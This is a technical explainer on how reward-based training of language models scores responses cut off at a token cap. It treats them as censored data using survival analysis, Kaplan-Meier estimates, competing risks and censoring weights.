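# Cut-off model responses as censored data in reward-based training

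## What happens when a training response hits its token limit

In reinforcement learning, a language model answers a question several times, a program scores each answer, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers use this method heavily for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer and a good response may contain thousands of words of working. They also limit the length of each response. Some responses reach that limit before they reach an answer, and the developer must choose what score, if any, to give them.

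### Tokens and the cap

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. The response ends when the software draws a special end token, so its length is not fixed in advance, a feature that *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) contrasts with classic reinforcement learning. Developers therefore set a token cap, the largest number of tokens a response may have. A response that reaches the cap without an end token is a cut-off response, and the share of such responses is the cut-off rate.

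Without a cap, one extremely long response could delay everything else. The software stores intermediate results for each token, so memory use grows with the response. Generation is also slow because the model produces tokens one at a time, whereas the later training computation handles all the tokens of a response in parallel. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *TAILROLL*, found that generation took 50% to 76% of a training step's time. *Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) puts the share at 64% to 82%, rising with the maximum response length.

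Much of that time is spent waiting. In the simplest set-up, the model cannot update until the last response in the batch is complete, and response lengths vary widely. On one workload modelled on production traffic, Gholipour and colleagues measured a median length of 77 tokens and a 99th percentile of 2,664. *SortedRL* (2026) describes batches of 512 in which 80% of responses finished within 3,000 tokens, while the last 5% could run to the limit.

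A cap shortens the wait but hides how long the longest responses would have been. When Gholipour and colleagues ran competition mathematics under a cap of 8,192 tokens, the median response length was 5,434 and the 99th percentile was exactly 8,192. In *PAEC*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a much tighter cap of 3,072 tokens because they lacked computing power, and about a tenth of their responses hit it at the start of training.

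### From a score to an update

*100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the basic loop. The model generates several responses to the same prompt, often 8 or 16. A checking program extracts each final answer and compares it with the known solution. A right answer usually gets a reward of 1, and a wrong one 0 or −1.

A response can finish and be right, finish and be wrong, or remain unfinished. The checker usually finds no answer in an unfinished response, but a model may state its answer and then keep writing until it is cut off. *GlyphBench* (2026), which scores models on reasoning puzzles, counts a cut-off response as correct if a correct answer can be extracted from it. Except in such cases, "unfinished" here means that there is no answer to check.

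The update depends on the advantage, which is the reward minus a baseline, the reward expected for that prompt. A right answer therefore counts for more on a question the model nearly always fails than on an easy one. The two dominant training procedures estimate the baseline in different ways.

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) takes it from the other responses to the same prompt. For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

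$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose a model produces eight responses to a problem, of which three are right, three are wrong and two are cut off. With a reward of 1 for the right responses and 0 for the rest, the mean reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each right response gets an advantage of +1.29, and each of the others gets −0.77. If all eight had received the same reward, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt at that step.

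Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older procedure, trains a second model alongside the first. This critic looks at the prompt and the text so far, written $s_t$, and predicts the reward to come, $V(s_t)$. The advantage of the token at position $t$ is then

$$A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\left[R_{t+l}+\gamma V(s_{t+l+1})-V(s_{t+l})\right],$$

where $R_t$ is the reward at position $t$ (zero until the last token, if only the final answer counts) and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are settings between 0 and 1 that control how much later surprises count. With both at 1 the sum collapses to the final reward minus $V(s_t)$: a token earns credit if the outcome beat the critic's prediction at that point.

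The update then raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one. Both procedures remove the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set amount in a single update, commonly about 20% of its old value.

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. When a cut-off response has a negative advantage, the update therefore lowers the probability of every token in it, including those in correct reasoning steps. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this a misleading signal, since those steps are penalized only because the response later hit the token limit.

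### Four treatments of a cut-off response

The simplest choice is to give a cut-off response zero reward, as if its answer were wrong. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in their final training runs, though they noted that some of the cut-off responses would have been correct if the model had finished them.

**Cut-off penalty.** A developer can also score a cut-off response lower than a complete but wrong one. The best-known version is in *DAPO* (2025), where right answers score 1, wrong answers score −1, and generation stops at 20,480 tokens. Responses longer than 16,384 tokens receive a deduction, even if they finish, and it grows steadily to a full point at the cap. A right answer of 18,432 tokens therefore scores 0.5, and a response cut off before it gives an answer scores −2, one point lower than a short wrong answer.

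**Exclusion** leaves a cut-off response's tokens out of the update. Full exclusion also drops the response from the group average used as the baseline. Update-only exclusion still counts its zero reward in that average, so the response affects the advantages of the others in its group. Some developers exclude selectively. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) describes a rule under which a cut-off response qualifies for exclusion only if its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them, a rough test for text stuck in a loop. The rule then excludes only a set proportion of the responses that qualify. Gholipour and colleagues instead exclude slow responses, which their scheduler stops at any length once enough others in the group have finished.

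The remaining option is to estimate how the response would have ended, either by letting the model continue it or by predicting the result, and to use that estimate as the reward. Continuing the response takes extra computation, and predicting the result requires a reliable predictor.

The table applies these treatments to the eight responses above. In the penalty row, cut-off responses get a reward of −1. The last row is based on an assumed 75% chance that each cut-off response would have ended correctly.

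| Treatment | Each right response | Each wrong response | Each cut-off response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 |
| Cut-off penalty | +1.12 | −0.16 | −1.44 |
| Full exclusion | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| Update-only exclusion | +1.29 | −0.77 | 0 |
| Estimated outcome | +0.98 | −1.26 | +0.42 |

The same three wrong responses appear in every row, but their advantage ranges from −0.16 to −1.26. Under GRPO, the choice of how to treat unfinished responses therefore also changes how strongly training discourages finished but wrong ones.

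### Brevity, rambling and premature answers

Critics worry that some rules for handling cut-off responses will teach a model to write too little, to keep writing without stopping, or to answer before it has worked through the problem. Testing these concerns requires measuring each effect.

Brevity, a fall in the average length of responses, may be harmless or even welcome. In the *GlyphBench* experiments, reinforcement learning cut the average response from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700 under a cap of roughly 32,000. The cut-off rate fell from 22.55% to 6.54%, and accuracy rose.

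When a model starts to ramble, writing on without reaching an answer, the share of its responses that are cut off rises. Average length is a poor measure of rambling because no recorded length can exceed the token limit.

A premature answer is a final answer that the reasoning does not yet support, and it is the hardest of these to detect. If responses get shorter and accuracy among finished responses falls, the model may be answering prematurely. But that accuracy can also fall because the model has started finishing hard problems on which it used to hit the cap. A better test is to make the model reason for longer on the same problem and see whether its answer improves.

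A response can also lack an answer because the model ended it too soon, and the word "truncated" sometimes covers this case. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) studied models after fine-tuning on example answers, not reinforcement learning. It counted a response as truncated if the reasoning section began but never properly closed. That includes overflow, where the text runs into the limit, and early stopping, where the model produces its end token in the middle of its reasoning.

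For one small open model, Olmo-3-7B, the proportion of truncated responses that had overflowed the token limit varied with both the task and the fine-tuning data. After fine-tuning on answers without a reasoning section, 41.8% of its responses to chemistry questions were truncated in this broad sense, and 39.8% of all responses had overflowed a limit of 32,768 tokens. On school mathematics problems, 55.1% of the same model's responses were truncated, but only 0.4% had overflowed. When the fine-tuning data included reasoning written by another model, 77.7% of the chemistry responses were truncated, but only 12.1% had overflowed. These figures come from one training run for each kind of data and 256 questions per task, though gaps that wide are unlikely to be noise.

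A higher limit might let some of the overflowed responses finish, but it would not change the ones that stopped early. Here, a response that stops itself early without an answer counts as finished and wrong, so a cut-off response has to be identified by a missing end token rather than a missing answer. A developer who used exclusion but tested for a missing answer would stop penalising models for giving up halfway.

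### Two possible goals

Whether a cut-off response should count as a failure depends on what the developer wants from the model. Write $L$ for the length a response would have if nothing stopped it, $C$ for the cap, and $Y=1$ if the finished response would be correct. The candidate goals are

$$\text{success within the cap}=P(L\le C,\;Y=1),\qquad \text{eventual success}=P(Y=1).$$

If the reward is meant to measure success within the cap of $C$ tokens, a cut-off response without an answer is a complete observation. The model did not answer within the cap, so a reward of zero is correct, however promising the unfinished work looked.

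When the goal is eventual success, the developer knows that the cut-off response's length $L$ is greater than $C$ (statisticians call such a length right-censored) but does not know $Y$. In the example of eight responses, three succeeded within the cap, but anywhere from three to five might have succeeded eventually. As a share of all responses, the width of this range equals the cut-off rate, which can be large. In one run, He and colleagues saw about 40% of responses cut off early. Some unfinished responses would never have ended, and it seems reasonable to count those as failures under either goal.

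The reason for the cap is usually the best guide to which goal applies. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a reward of 1 only to responses that are correct and within a length threshold. The purpose of that training is short reasoning, so success within the cap is the goal. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, trained under a cap of 3,072 tokens because they lacked the resources for a longer one, then tested their models with up to 8,192. Their training reward therefore measured success within a tighter limit than their test imposed, and they acknowledge that the cap may have selected against long responses.

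## Censored lengths: what survival analysis offers and what it assumes

A developer who trains under a tighter length cap than the test allows, as Yang and colleagues did, would like to know how the cut-off responses would have ended. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial closes while some patients are still alive, because they know only a minimum survival time for those patients. Survival analysis is the branch of statistics that deals with such records. A developer can use it to learn a good deal about response lengths when caps differ from one response to the next, but almost nothing about lengths beyond a cap that all responses share.

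### Finishing length and hazard

As before, $C$ is the cap and $L$ is a response's length without one, here called the finishing length. For each response the trainer sees only

$$U=\min(L,C),\qquad \Delta=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } L\le C\\ 0 & \text{if } L>C.\end{cases}$$

$U$ is the recorded length, and $\Delta$ is 1 if the model reached its end token and 0 if the length is right-censored. Training with a single length cap produces Type I censoring, in which every case has the same fixed limit. *Lecture 3*, a set of course notes on survival analysis, gives the example of an investigator who follows five start-ups for 1.75 years to see when each lands its first contract.

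Two functions describe the lengths. The survival function $S(t)=P(L>t)$ is the chance that a response is still going after $t$ tokens. The hazard $h(t)=P(L=t\mid L\ge t)$ is the chance that a response which has got as far as token $t$ ends there. To outlast $t$ tokens a response must pass every earlier chance to end, so

$$S(t)=\prod_{k\le t}\bigl(1-h(k)\bigr).$$

The probability a language model gives the end token at each step is close to a hazard. *Survival-Guided Length Control for Efficient Diffusion Language Models* (Kobyzev, Ghaddar and Cui, 2026) uses this to save computation. Diffusion language models start from a blank stretch of text of preset length and fill it in over many passes, so a stretch that is too long wastes computation. The method makes one pass over a long blank, treats the end-token probability at each position as the hazard, and sums the survival function to get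 an expected length. On five reasoning and coding benchmarks, two models ran about three to seven times faster, and no score fell by more than its reported standard deviation. Giving every prompt the same average length usually lowered accuracy, by up to about three percentage points.

That forecast does not use cut-off responses, and Kobyzev and colleagues did not change training. It is also hard to apply to ordinary models, which write from left to right. Their end-token probability depends on the text so far, and the text beyond the cap does not exist until the model generates it.

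### Censored data and truncated data

Machine-learning papers often call a cut-off response "truncated", but in statistics a truncated case is missing from the sample altogether, while a censored case stays in it with partial information. In an example of truncation from *Lecture 3*, a researcher finds that patients who refilled a prescription at least once lived longer than a matched control group. The refills may have had no effect. Patients had to live long enough to collect one, so the researcher selected them partly by how long they lived.

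A trainer who excludes cut-off responses selects by length in the same way. Suppose 40 of 100 responses hit the cap. Before exclusion the data are censored, and the trainer knows that 40% of responses run longer than $C$. After exclusion 60 responses remain, all within the cap, and nothing in them reveals that longer ones existed. Their lengths follow the right-truncated distribution

$$P(L=t\mid L\le C)=\frac{P(L=t)}{1-S(C)},\qquad t\le C,$$

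and the share of them that are right is accuracy among finished responses, $P(Y=1\mid L\le C)$. Exclusion thus turns censored data into truncated data. The trainer could still keep count of the missing responses, but the remaining sample no longer carries that information.

### The Kaplan-Meier estimator by hand

Suppose we run eight responses under different caps and want to estimate how likely a response is to finish within 300 tokens. Four finish, at 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens. The other four hit their caps at 150, 250, 350 and 450 tokens.

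Dropping the cut-off responses leaves four, of which three finished by 300 tokens, a share of 0.75. This is too high even for these eight responses, because only three finished by 300 tokens and at most two more could have (those with caps of 150 and 250). The true share is therefore between 0.375 and 0.625. Treating each cap as a finishing length gives 0.625, the top of that range, because it assumes that those two responses were about to end when they were cut off.

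The Kaplan-Meier estimator uses each response for as long as the trainer could observe it. At each length $t_j$ where some response finishes, let $n_j$ be the number still under observation just before and $d_j$ the number that finish. Then

$$\hat S(t)=\prod_{t_j\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_j}{n_j}\right).$$

| Tokens | Under observation | Finish here | Share that continue | Estimated $S$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
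| 100 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| 200 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.729 |
| 300 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.547 |
| 400 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.273 |

The response capped at 150 tokens is one of the eight counted at 100 tokens, but it is no longer counted by 200. The estimated chance that a response finishes within 300 tokens is 1 − 0.547, or 0.453.

We can get the same number by redistributing weights. Each response starts with a weight of 1/8. When one hits its cap, we split its weight equally among the responses still running. The response capped at 150 tokens has its eighth split among six others, so the one that finishes at 200 has a weight of 0.146. By 300 tokens the weight has grown to 0.182, and 0.125 + 0.146 + 0.182 is again 0.453. This version makes it easy to see the assumption that a response capped at 150 tokens would have gone on much like the six that were still running.

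No responses are observed beyond 450 tokens, so the survival curve stops at 0.273, and we can't tell from the data when the remaining 27% would end, or whether they would. We can still estimate the median length (400 tokens, against 250 among the finished responses alone), but not the mean, because it equals the area under the whole survival curve.

In *Estimation of Language Model Generation Length under a Context Window*, Nagpal (2025) tested the estimator on a large set of conversations between people and a chatbot. The last reply in each conversation served as the response and everything before it as the prompt. Nagpal then limited the prompt and response to a combined 512 tokens, so a reply to a 400-token prompt was cut off after 112 tokens. The data included the full replies, so Nagpal knew the true share that had at most 256 tokens, which was 49.1%.

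| Method | Estimate, training split | Estimate, test split |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 0.491 | 0.491 |
| Drop cut-off responses | 0.601 | 0.653 |
| Treat caps as finishing lengths | 0.527 | 0.598 |
| Kaplan-Meier | 0.480 | 0.466 |

Kaplan-Meier came closest on both splits, and dropping the cut-off responses did worst. Both Kaplan-Meier estimates are slightly low, as they would be if replies late in long conversations tended to be short. Those replies have the tightest caps, and the method treats them as if they would have run as long as the others.

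The shared window matters here because it gave each response its own cap. Under a single cap $C$, no response is cut off before $C$, so the Kaplan-Meier curve below $C$ is the share of responses still going at each length. Treating caps as finishing lengths then gives the same answer at every length below $C$, but dropping the cut-off responses still gives a wrong one.

### Right and wrong answers as competing events

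A reward depends on how a response ends as well as when. Statisticians use the term competing risks when a case can end in more than one way and one ending rules out the others. A patient who dies of a heart attack can no longer die of cancer, and a response that ends with a wrong answer can no longer end with a right one.

Each ending has its own hazard. Let $h_1(t)$ be the chance that a response still going at token $t$ ends there with a right answer, and $h_2(t)$ the chance that it ends there with a wrong one. The cumulative incidence of ending $k$ is the probability that it has happened by $t$:

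$$F_k(t)=\sum_{u\le t}S(u-1)\,h_k(u),\qquad F_1(t)+F_2(t)+S(t)=1.$$

Suppose the responses of 100 and 300 tokens in the example were right and those of 200 and 400 were wrong. Adding up the earlier weights gives a cumulative incidence by 400 tokens of 0.125 + 0.182 = 0.307 for right answers and 0.419 for wrong ones. The remaining 0.273 is the estimated probability that a response is still unfinished at 400 tokens.

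Running Kaplan-Meier on the right answers and treating the wrong ones as censored gives 1 − (7/8 × 3/4) = 0.344, which is too high. This method shifts the weight of the wrong answer at 200 tokens to later responses, as if that response might still come out right. *Inverse probability of treatment-weighted competing risks analysis*, a study of side effects after prostate cancer treatment, warns against this error. The figure of 0.344 would be meaningful only in a hypothetical world where no response could end wrongly, and only if right and wrong endings were independent. *Competing risks data in clinical oncology* describes independence as untestable and recommends cumulative incidence because it doesn't require that assumption.

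In these terms, success within the cap is $F_1(C)$, which the trainer observes fully. Training maximises this quantity when cut-off responses get zero reward. Eventual success is the value $F_1$ would reach if no response were cut off.

### Ten models under one cap

Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026), in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, applied competing-risks analysis to language models. They tested ten open models from the Qwen and Gemma families on 2,787 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Each model answered each problem ten times, with extended thinking switched off and a cap of 4,096 tokens per response. Of the 278,700 responses, 9,523 (3.42%) hit the cap.

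One problem asks for the least odd prime factor of $2019^8+1$, which is 97. In one attempt, the model Qwen3-8B found it in 1,478 tokens. In another, it made an arithmetic slip when dividing by 97, rejected the right answer and settled on 353 after 3,032 tokens. A third attempt tried small primes one at a time and was still testing 43 when it reached the token cap.

The cut-off rate varied widely between models. The table shows four of the ten, with percentages calculated from the counts Jiang and colleagues report for 1,387 problems held back for evaluation. The last column gives two figures, the first assuming that every cut-off response would have been wrong and the second that every one would have been right.

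| Model | Right within cap | Wrong within cap | Cut off | Accuracy among finished | Possible eventual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 77.9% | 21.9% | 0.2% | 78.0% | 77.9–78.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 82.0% | 15.3% | 2.7% | 84.3% | 82.0–84.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.2% | 2.1% | 9.7% | 97.7% | 88.2–97.9% |
| Gemma4-31B | 97.3% | 2.4% | 0.3% | 97.6% | 97.3–97.6% |

Qwen3.5-9B matches Gemma4-31B in accuracy among finished responses but trails it by nine points within the cap. It is unknown which model would do better with no cap, because the range for Qwen3.5-9B contains the range for Gemma4-31B.

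To describe the path to these totals, Jiang and colleagues fitted a hazard for each ending $k$ and each model $m$:

$$h_k(s\mid x,m)=\exp\{x^\top\beta_k+\log s+\alpha_{km}(s)\}.$$

Here $s$ is the response's length so far as a fraction of the cap, and $x$ holds ten numbers that the method computes from the question's text alone to summarise the problem's subject and difficulty. The term $\alpha_{km}(s)$ lets each model's hazard rise or fall as the response grows. A finished response contributes to the fit through the hazard of the ending it had and the probability of lasting that long. A cut-off response contributes only the probability of lasting to the cap.

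For all ten models, the hazard of a right answer rose early and then fell. The hazard of a wrong answer varied more between models. In the Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models and Gemma4-31B, it eventually overtook the hazard of a right answer, so on a typical problem a response that finished very late was more likely to be wrong than right. In the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models and Gemma4-26B, it stayed lower throughout. These models also hit the cap most often. Their late answers were still mostly right, so it is plausible that many of their cut-off responses were on the way to a right answer too. But the fitted curves end at 4,096 tokens, and Jiang and colleagues do not extend them.

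The fit predicted outcomes on the held-back problems better than simpler versions did. Its average squared error across all token budgets was 6.4% lower than without the information about the problem, and 3.0% lower than with hazards that stay constant over the response. But at the full cap it predicted too many unfinished responses and too few wrong ones, and it predicted that right answers to the hardest problems would come earlier than they did.

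Jiang and colleagues used the fitted model in two ways, both after training. The first was to choose a model and a token budget for each question before generating anything. Under hypothetical prices based mainly on model size, this cut costs by 53% compared with always using Gemma4-31B, while accuracy fell from 97.3% to 96.4%. A simpler method that looked up similar questions saved 44%. When every model had the same base price, the saving shrank to between 6% and 12%, and accuracy fell by more than the researchers' one-point limit. Most choices kept the full cap, so the savings are little evidence of the value of adjusting token budgets.

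The second use was to predict how often at least one of several attempts would succeed. With ten attempts of 512 tokens each, the observed rate was 51%. Compounding the predicted chance of a single success gave 90%, because it underestimated how much problems differ. Repeated attempts help little on a problem the model nearly always fails. Correcting for that variation lowered the prediction to 52%.

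### Weighting the responses that finished

Kaplan-Meier and cumulative incidence produce estimates for a whole group of responses. A training update needs a number for each response, and inverse probability of censoring weighting supplies one. It sets cut-off responses aside and gives extra weight to finished responses of the kind that caps usually stop. Write $G(t\mid x)=P(C\ge t\mid x)$ for the chance that a response to prompt $x$ has a cap of at least $t$ tokens. Then

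$$P(Y=1)=E\left[\frac{\Delta\,Y}{G(L\mid x)}\right].$$

The formula works because a response of length $L$ finishes with probability $G(L\mid x)$, and dividing by that probability makes up for similar responses that were cut off. Matsouaka and Atem (2020), in *Regression with a right-censored predictor, using inverse probability weighting methods*, describe a case with weight $W$ as representing itself and $W-1$ censored cases.

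If $G$ is unknown, a trainer can estimate it by running Kaplan-Meier with the roles reversed, treating hitting a cap as the event and finishing as the censoring. In the example of eight, seven responses are under observation when the first cap takes effect at 150 tokens, and six remain afterward. The response that finishes at 200 therefore gets a weight of 7/6, and one eighth of that is 0.146, the same as before. The two values match because Kaplan-Meier is itself an average with censoring weights, a result that *The Kaplan-Meier Estimator as a Sum over Units* (2025) cites.

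*Inverse-Weighted Survival Games* (Han, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) sets out two conditions for such weights. The first is that the censoring time must be independent of the event time, given the known features of a case. For rewards, the cap must also be independent of whether the answer would be right. The second condition, positivity, is that any length that can occur must have some chance of being observed. Real data rarely meet this condition for the longest cases, so analysts choose a maximum time and draw no conclusions beyond it.

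**One fixed cap fails the second condition.** $G$ equals 1 up to $C$ and 0 beyond it. Every finished response therefore gets a weight of 1, and the weighted average reward is the share of responses that were right within the cap, which is the same average a trainer gets by scoring cut-off responses as zero. No finished response is longer than $C$, so none can represent the longer responses that were cut off. The trainer's records would be the same whether all of those longer responses would have been right or all of them wrong.

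Varying the cap between responses helps to a limited extent. Suppose a trainer randomly assigns a cap of 4,000 tokens to 80% of responses and 16,000 to the other 20%, for an average allowance of 6,400 tokens. A response that finishes at 3,000 tokens gets a weight of 1, and one that finishes at 10,000 gets a weight of 5. The weighted average then estimates success within 16,000 tokens, using 40% of the allowance that a uniform cap of 16,000 would need. The estimate is noisier, because a few long responses count five times each. It also can't measure eventual success unless practically all responses finish within 16,000 tokens.

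The lottery matters as much as the variety. Many practical reasons for varying a cap tie it to length:

- A developer may allow more tokens for harder problems.
- A window shared with the prompt, as in Nagpal's simulation, gives the tightest caps to the longest prompts.
- Gholipour and colleagues' scheduler stops the slowest responses to a prompt once enough of the others have finished. *Lecture 3* describes the same design, under the name Type II censoring, for studies that end after a set number of failures. It does no harm within one prompt, but the stopping point comes later for prompts with long responses, so pooling prompts can mislead.

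The trainer can handle differences between prompts by working out $G$ separately for each one. A rule that stops responses because they seem unlikely to succeed is a worse problem, because the long responses it leaves running are the promising ones, and giving them extra weight makes the model look better than it is. Statisticians call censoring informative when the cases that leave observation have different prospects from those that stay, as when the sickest patients drop out of a trial.

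It is impossible to tell from the data alone whether event and censoring times are independent. In an example from *Lecture 3*, the two depend on each other, and the hazard among cases still under observation rises steadily even though the true hazard is constant. A population with independent times and a true hazard that rises in the same way would produce the same records. Medical researchers often have to argue that their censoring is harmless, but a trainer can ensure it by setting the length caps at random, provided the model does not know its cap and adjust its response to it.

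### A missing reward and hard problems

The length of a cut-off response is censored, but its reward is usually missing altogether, and rewards are more likely to be missing on hard problems.

The coefficients that Jiang and colleagues fitted are consistent with this. Of the features they derived from difficulty labels, the first had by far the largest effect. A one-standard-deviation increase in it roughly halved the hazard of a right answer but lowered the hazard of a wrong one by only about 7%. Problems that score high on this feature therefore lose more right answers than they gain wrong ones, and more of their responses are still unfinished at any given length.

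Dropping the missing rewards makes the sample easier than the problem set. Suppose a model gives ten responses to each of two problems. On the easy problem, all ten finish and nine are right. On the hard one, five finish and two are right. Pooling the finished responses gives 11 right out of 15, or 73%. Even if the five cut-off responses would have been right as often as the finished ones on the same problem, the success rate across all 20 responses would be 65%.

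That last assumption is doubtful. Two responses to the same problem may differ in length because one follows a wrong approach or because one includes checks of earlier steps. Weighting by prompt cannot distinguish these cases, since both responses have the same prompt. Determining which kind a cut-off response was requires its continuation or a good prediction of it.

### Weights inside the training update

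So far, researchers appear to have used Kaplan-Meier curves and cumulative incidence only to measure language models, not to train them. Censoring weights have been used for training in other fields. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Survival Outcomes Under Censoring* (2026) combines them with the usual correction for learning from another policy's decisions, and uses the result to train policies that aim for longer survival.

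Several recent methods for training language models also use inverse weights, but to correct for stopping points that the trainer has randomised. *Not all tokens are needed (NAT)* (2026) computes a GRPO update on a random opening stretch of each response. It divides each token's contribution by the probability that the stretch includes that token, and proves that the average update then matches the one from the full response. *PS-PPO* (2026) proves a similar result. Both proofs treat each token's contribution as fixed. Under GRPO, that contribution includes the advantage, which depends on the final reward. The weights can therefore make up for tokens left out of the update, but they cannot supply a reward that nobody observed.

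Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Need to Complete Every Rollout?*, stop the generation itself. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a response and a stronger teacher model gives feedback on every token. Their method, STOPD, draws a random stopping point before the student begins. If all positions up to the maximum $C$ were equally likely, the student would be allowed to reach token $t$ with probability $(C-t+1)/C$, and the feedback there would be weighted by the inverse of that probability. The last position would then have a weight of $C$, which could be many thousands. STOPD therefore stops only at the ends of blocks of $K$ tokens, which lowers the largest weight to $C/K$. It generated 25% to 48% fewer tokens than ordinary distillation and reached similar accuracy.

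The stopping point in STOPD is independent of the response by design, and every position up to the maximum has some chance of being reached, so both conditions hold. The method works because the teacher's feedback on a token depends only on the text up to that token. If the reward is for the final answer instead, the credit for an early token depends on how the response ends, and a response stopped halfway has no reward to weight.

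*DUET* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to using censoring weights for final-answer rewards. Its trainer checks each response for an answer in a recognisable format. If none has appeared by a certain length, typically the 80th percentile for recent finished responses, the trainer lets the response continue with probability $\varepsilon$, normally 5%, and otherwise stops it. It leaves stopped responses out of the update and multiplies the contribution of those that continue by $1/\varepsilon$, or 20. The rule depends on the text, which would normally make the censoring informative, but each response without an answer has a known chance of continuing. Hu and colleagues argue that simply dropping these responses would bias learning "toward the prompts the policy already solves".

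If 100 responses reach the threshold without an answer, about five continue, and each counts as twenty. This weighting keeps the average correct, at least when the baseline does not depend on the response itself. GRPO's baseline is the group average, which does depend on the response, so the weighting corrects the average only approximately.

In one comparison, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with this stopping rule alone scored 61.3% on a set of 500 MATH problems, compared with 56.4% for plain GRPO, and trained almost twice as fast. Changing $\varepsilon$ from 1% to 20% moved the full method's score by less than a point, which Hu and colleagues attributed to noise. The smallest value they compared was 1%, so the results do not show whether plain dropping would have been worse, or by how much.

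DUET also has a hard limit, 3,072 tokens in these experiments. Its weights can correct for responses that its own rule stopped before that limit, but not for those that would have run past it. Even with this correction, the full method made responses much shorter, with a median of about 330 tokens against 511 under GRPO. Hu and colleagues attribute this partly to the stopping rule and partly to a separate feature of DUET that gives more attempts to prompts with short responses.

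## What each scoring rule makes a model maximise

Censoring weights need caps that vary at random. Most developers use one fixed cap and a simpler rule: they score a cut-off response as zero, penalise it or exclude it. Each of these rules steers training towards a different quantity. To find out which, we can work out the average update for a single prompt in terms of two probabilities:

$$q=P(L\le C),\qquad a=P(Y=1\mid L\le C).$$

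Here $q$ is the chance that a response finishes before the cap, and $a$ is accuracy among finished responses.

### Zero reward

Training moves the model's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest, written $\nabla E[R]$. If $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the model writes response $y$, that direction is

$$\nabla E[R]=\sum_y R(y)\,\nabla\pi(y)=E\bigl[R\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\bigr].$$

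The last form is useful because a trainer can estimate it by sampling responses and weighting the gradient of each one's log-probability by its reward. Subtracting a baseline from the reward doesn't change the expected gradient if the baseline doesn't depend on the response, because the probabilities of all responses sum to 1 and so $E[\nabla\log\pi(y)]=0$.

With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for everything else, including cut-off responses, the expected reward and its gradient are

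$$E[R]=P(L\le C,\;Y=1)=qa,\qquad \nabla(qa)=q\,\nabla a+a\,\nabla q.$$

He and colleagues derive this product and note that a model can raise it by finishing more often or by answering more accurately when it finishes. Suppose 40% of responses hit the cap and 75% of the rest are right, so the finishing rate is $q=0.6$ and the accuracy of finished responses is $a=0.75$. A one-point rise in the finishing rate then adds 0.75 points to the expected reward, while a one-point rise in accuracy adds 0.6. When many responses hit the cap, the finishing rate may also be easier to change than accuracy, and most of the early gains in He and colleagues' run came from finishing more often.

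The zero that He and colleagues describe as erroneous is an error only for eventual success, since $qa$ is exactly success within the cap. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of ways to make training cheaper, says the same of shortened responses in general: an update can be unbiased for the objective with the limit and still biased for the one without it. For eventual success, let $u$ be the share of cut-off responses that would have come out right. Then

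$$P(Y=1)=qa+(1-q)\,u.$$

Giving cut-off responses zero reward leaves out the second term, and the gradient of that term is the bias. The bias disappears if every response finishes or if the cut-off ones could never have succeeded. The objective also depends on the cap, so a developer who raises the cap in stages trains the model to maximise a different quantity at each stage.

GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that with rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO would maximise $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ if the group were large enough to give the exact mean and standard deviation. Here $p$, the probability of a reward of 1, is $qa$. The function always rises with $p$, so on a single prompt the behaviour that maximises $p$ also maximises the function.

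The division does change how much weight each prompt gets, because it multiplies the prompt's gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the fraction of responses that succeed. This factor is 2 when half the responses succeed and about 4.6 when only 5% do. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this a difficulty bias in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and recommend dropping the division. A prompt can get the extra weight because it is hard or just because good answers to it rarely fit under the length cap. The derivations below leave the division out, since it changes only the size of each prompt's update.

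### Penalties and discounts

If a cut-off response scores $-\lambda$ instead of 0, the expected reward becomes

$$qa-\lambda(1-q),\qquad\text{with gradient}\quad q\,\nabla a+(a+\lambda)\,\nabla q.$$

The penalty subtracts $\lambda$ times the cut-off rate, which has the same effect as adding $\lambda$ to the reward of every response that finishes, right or wrong. In the example above, setting $\lambda = 1$ raises the value of a one-point gain in the finishing rate from 0.75 to 1.75 and leaves the value of the same gain in accuracy at 0.6.

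Only the relative gaps between scores affect the direction of the update. *DAPO* scores a right answer 1, a short wrong one −1 and a response cut off without an answer −2. This is equivalent to scoring them 1, 0 and −0.5, which is a penalty of 0.5 for being cut off.

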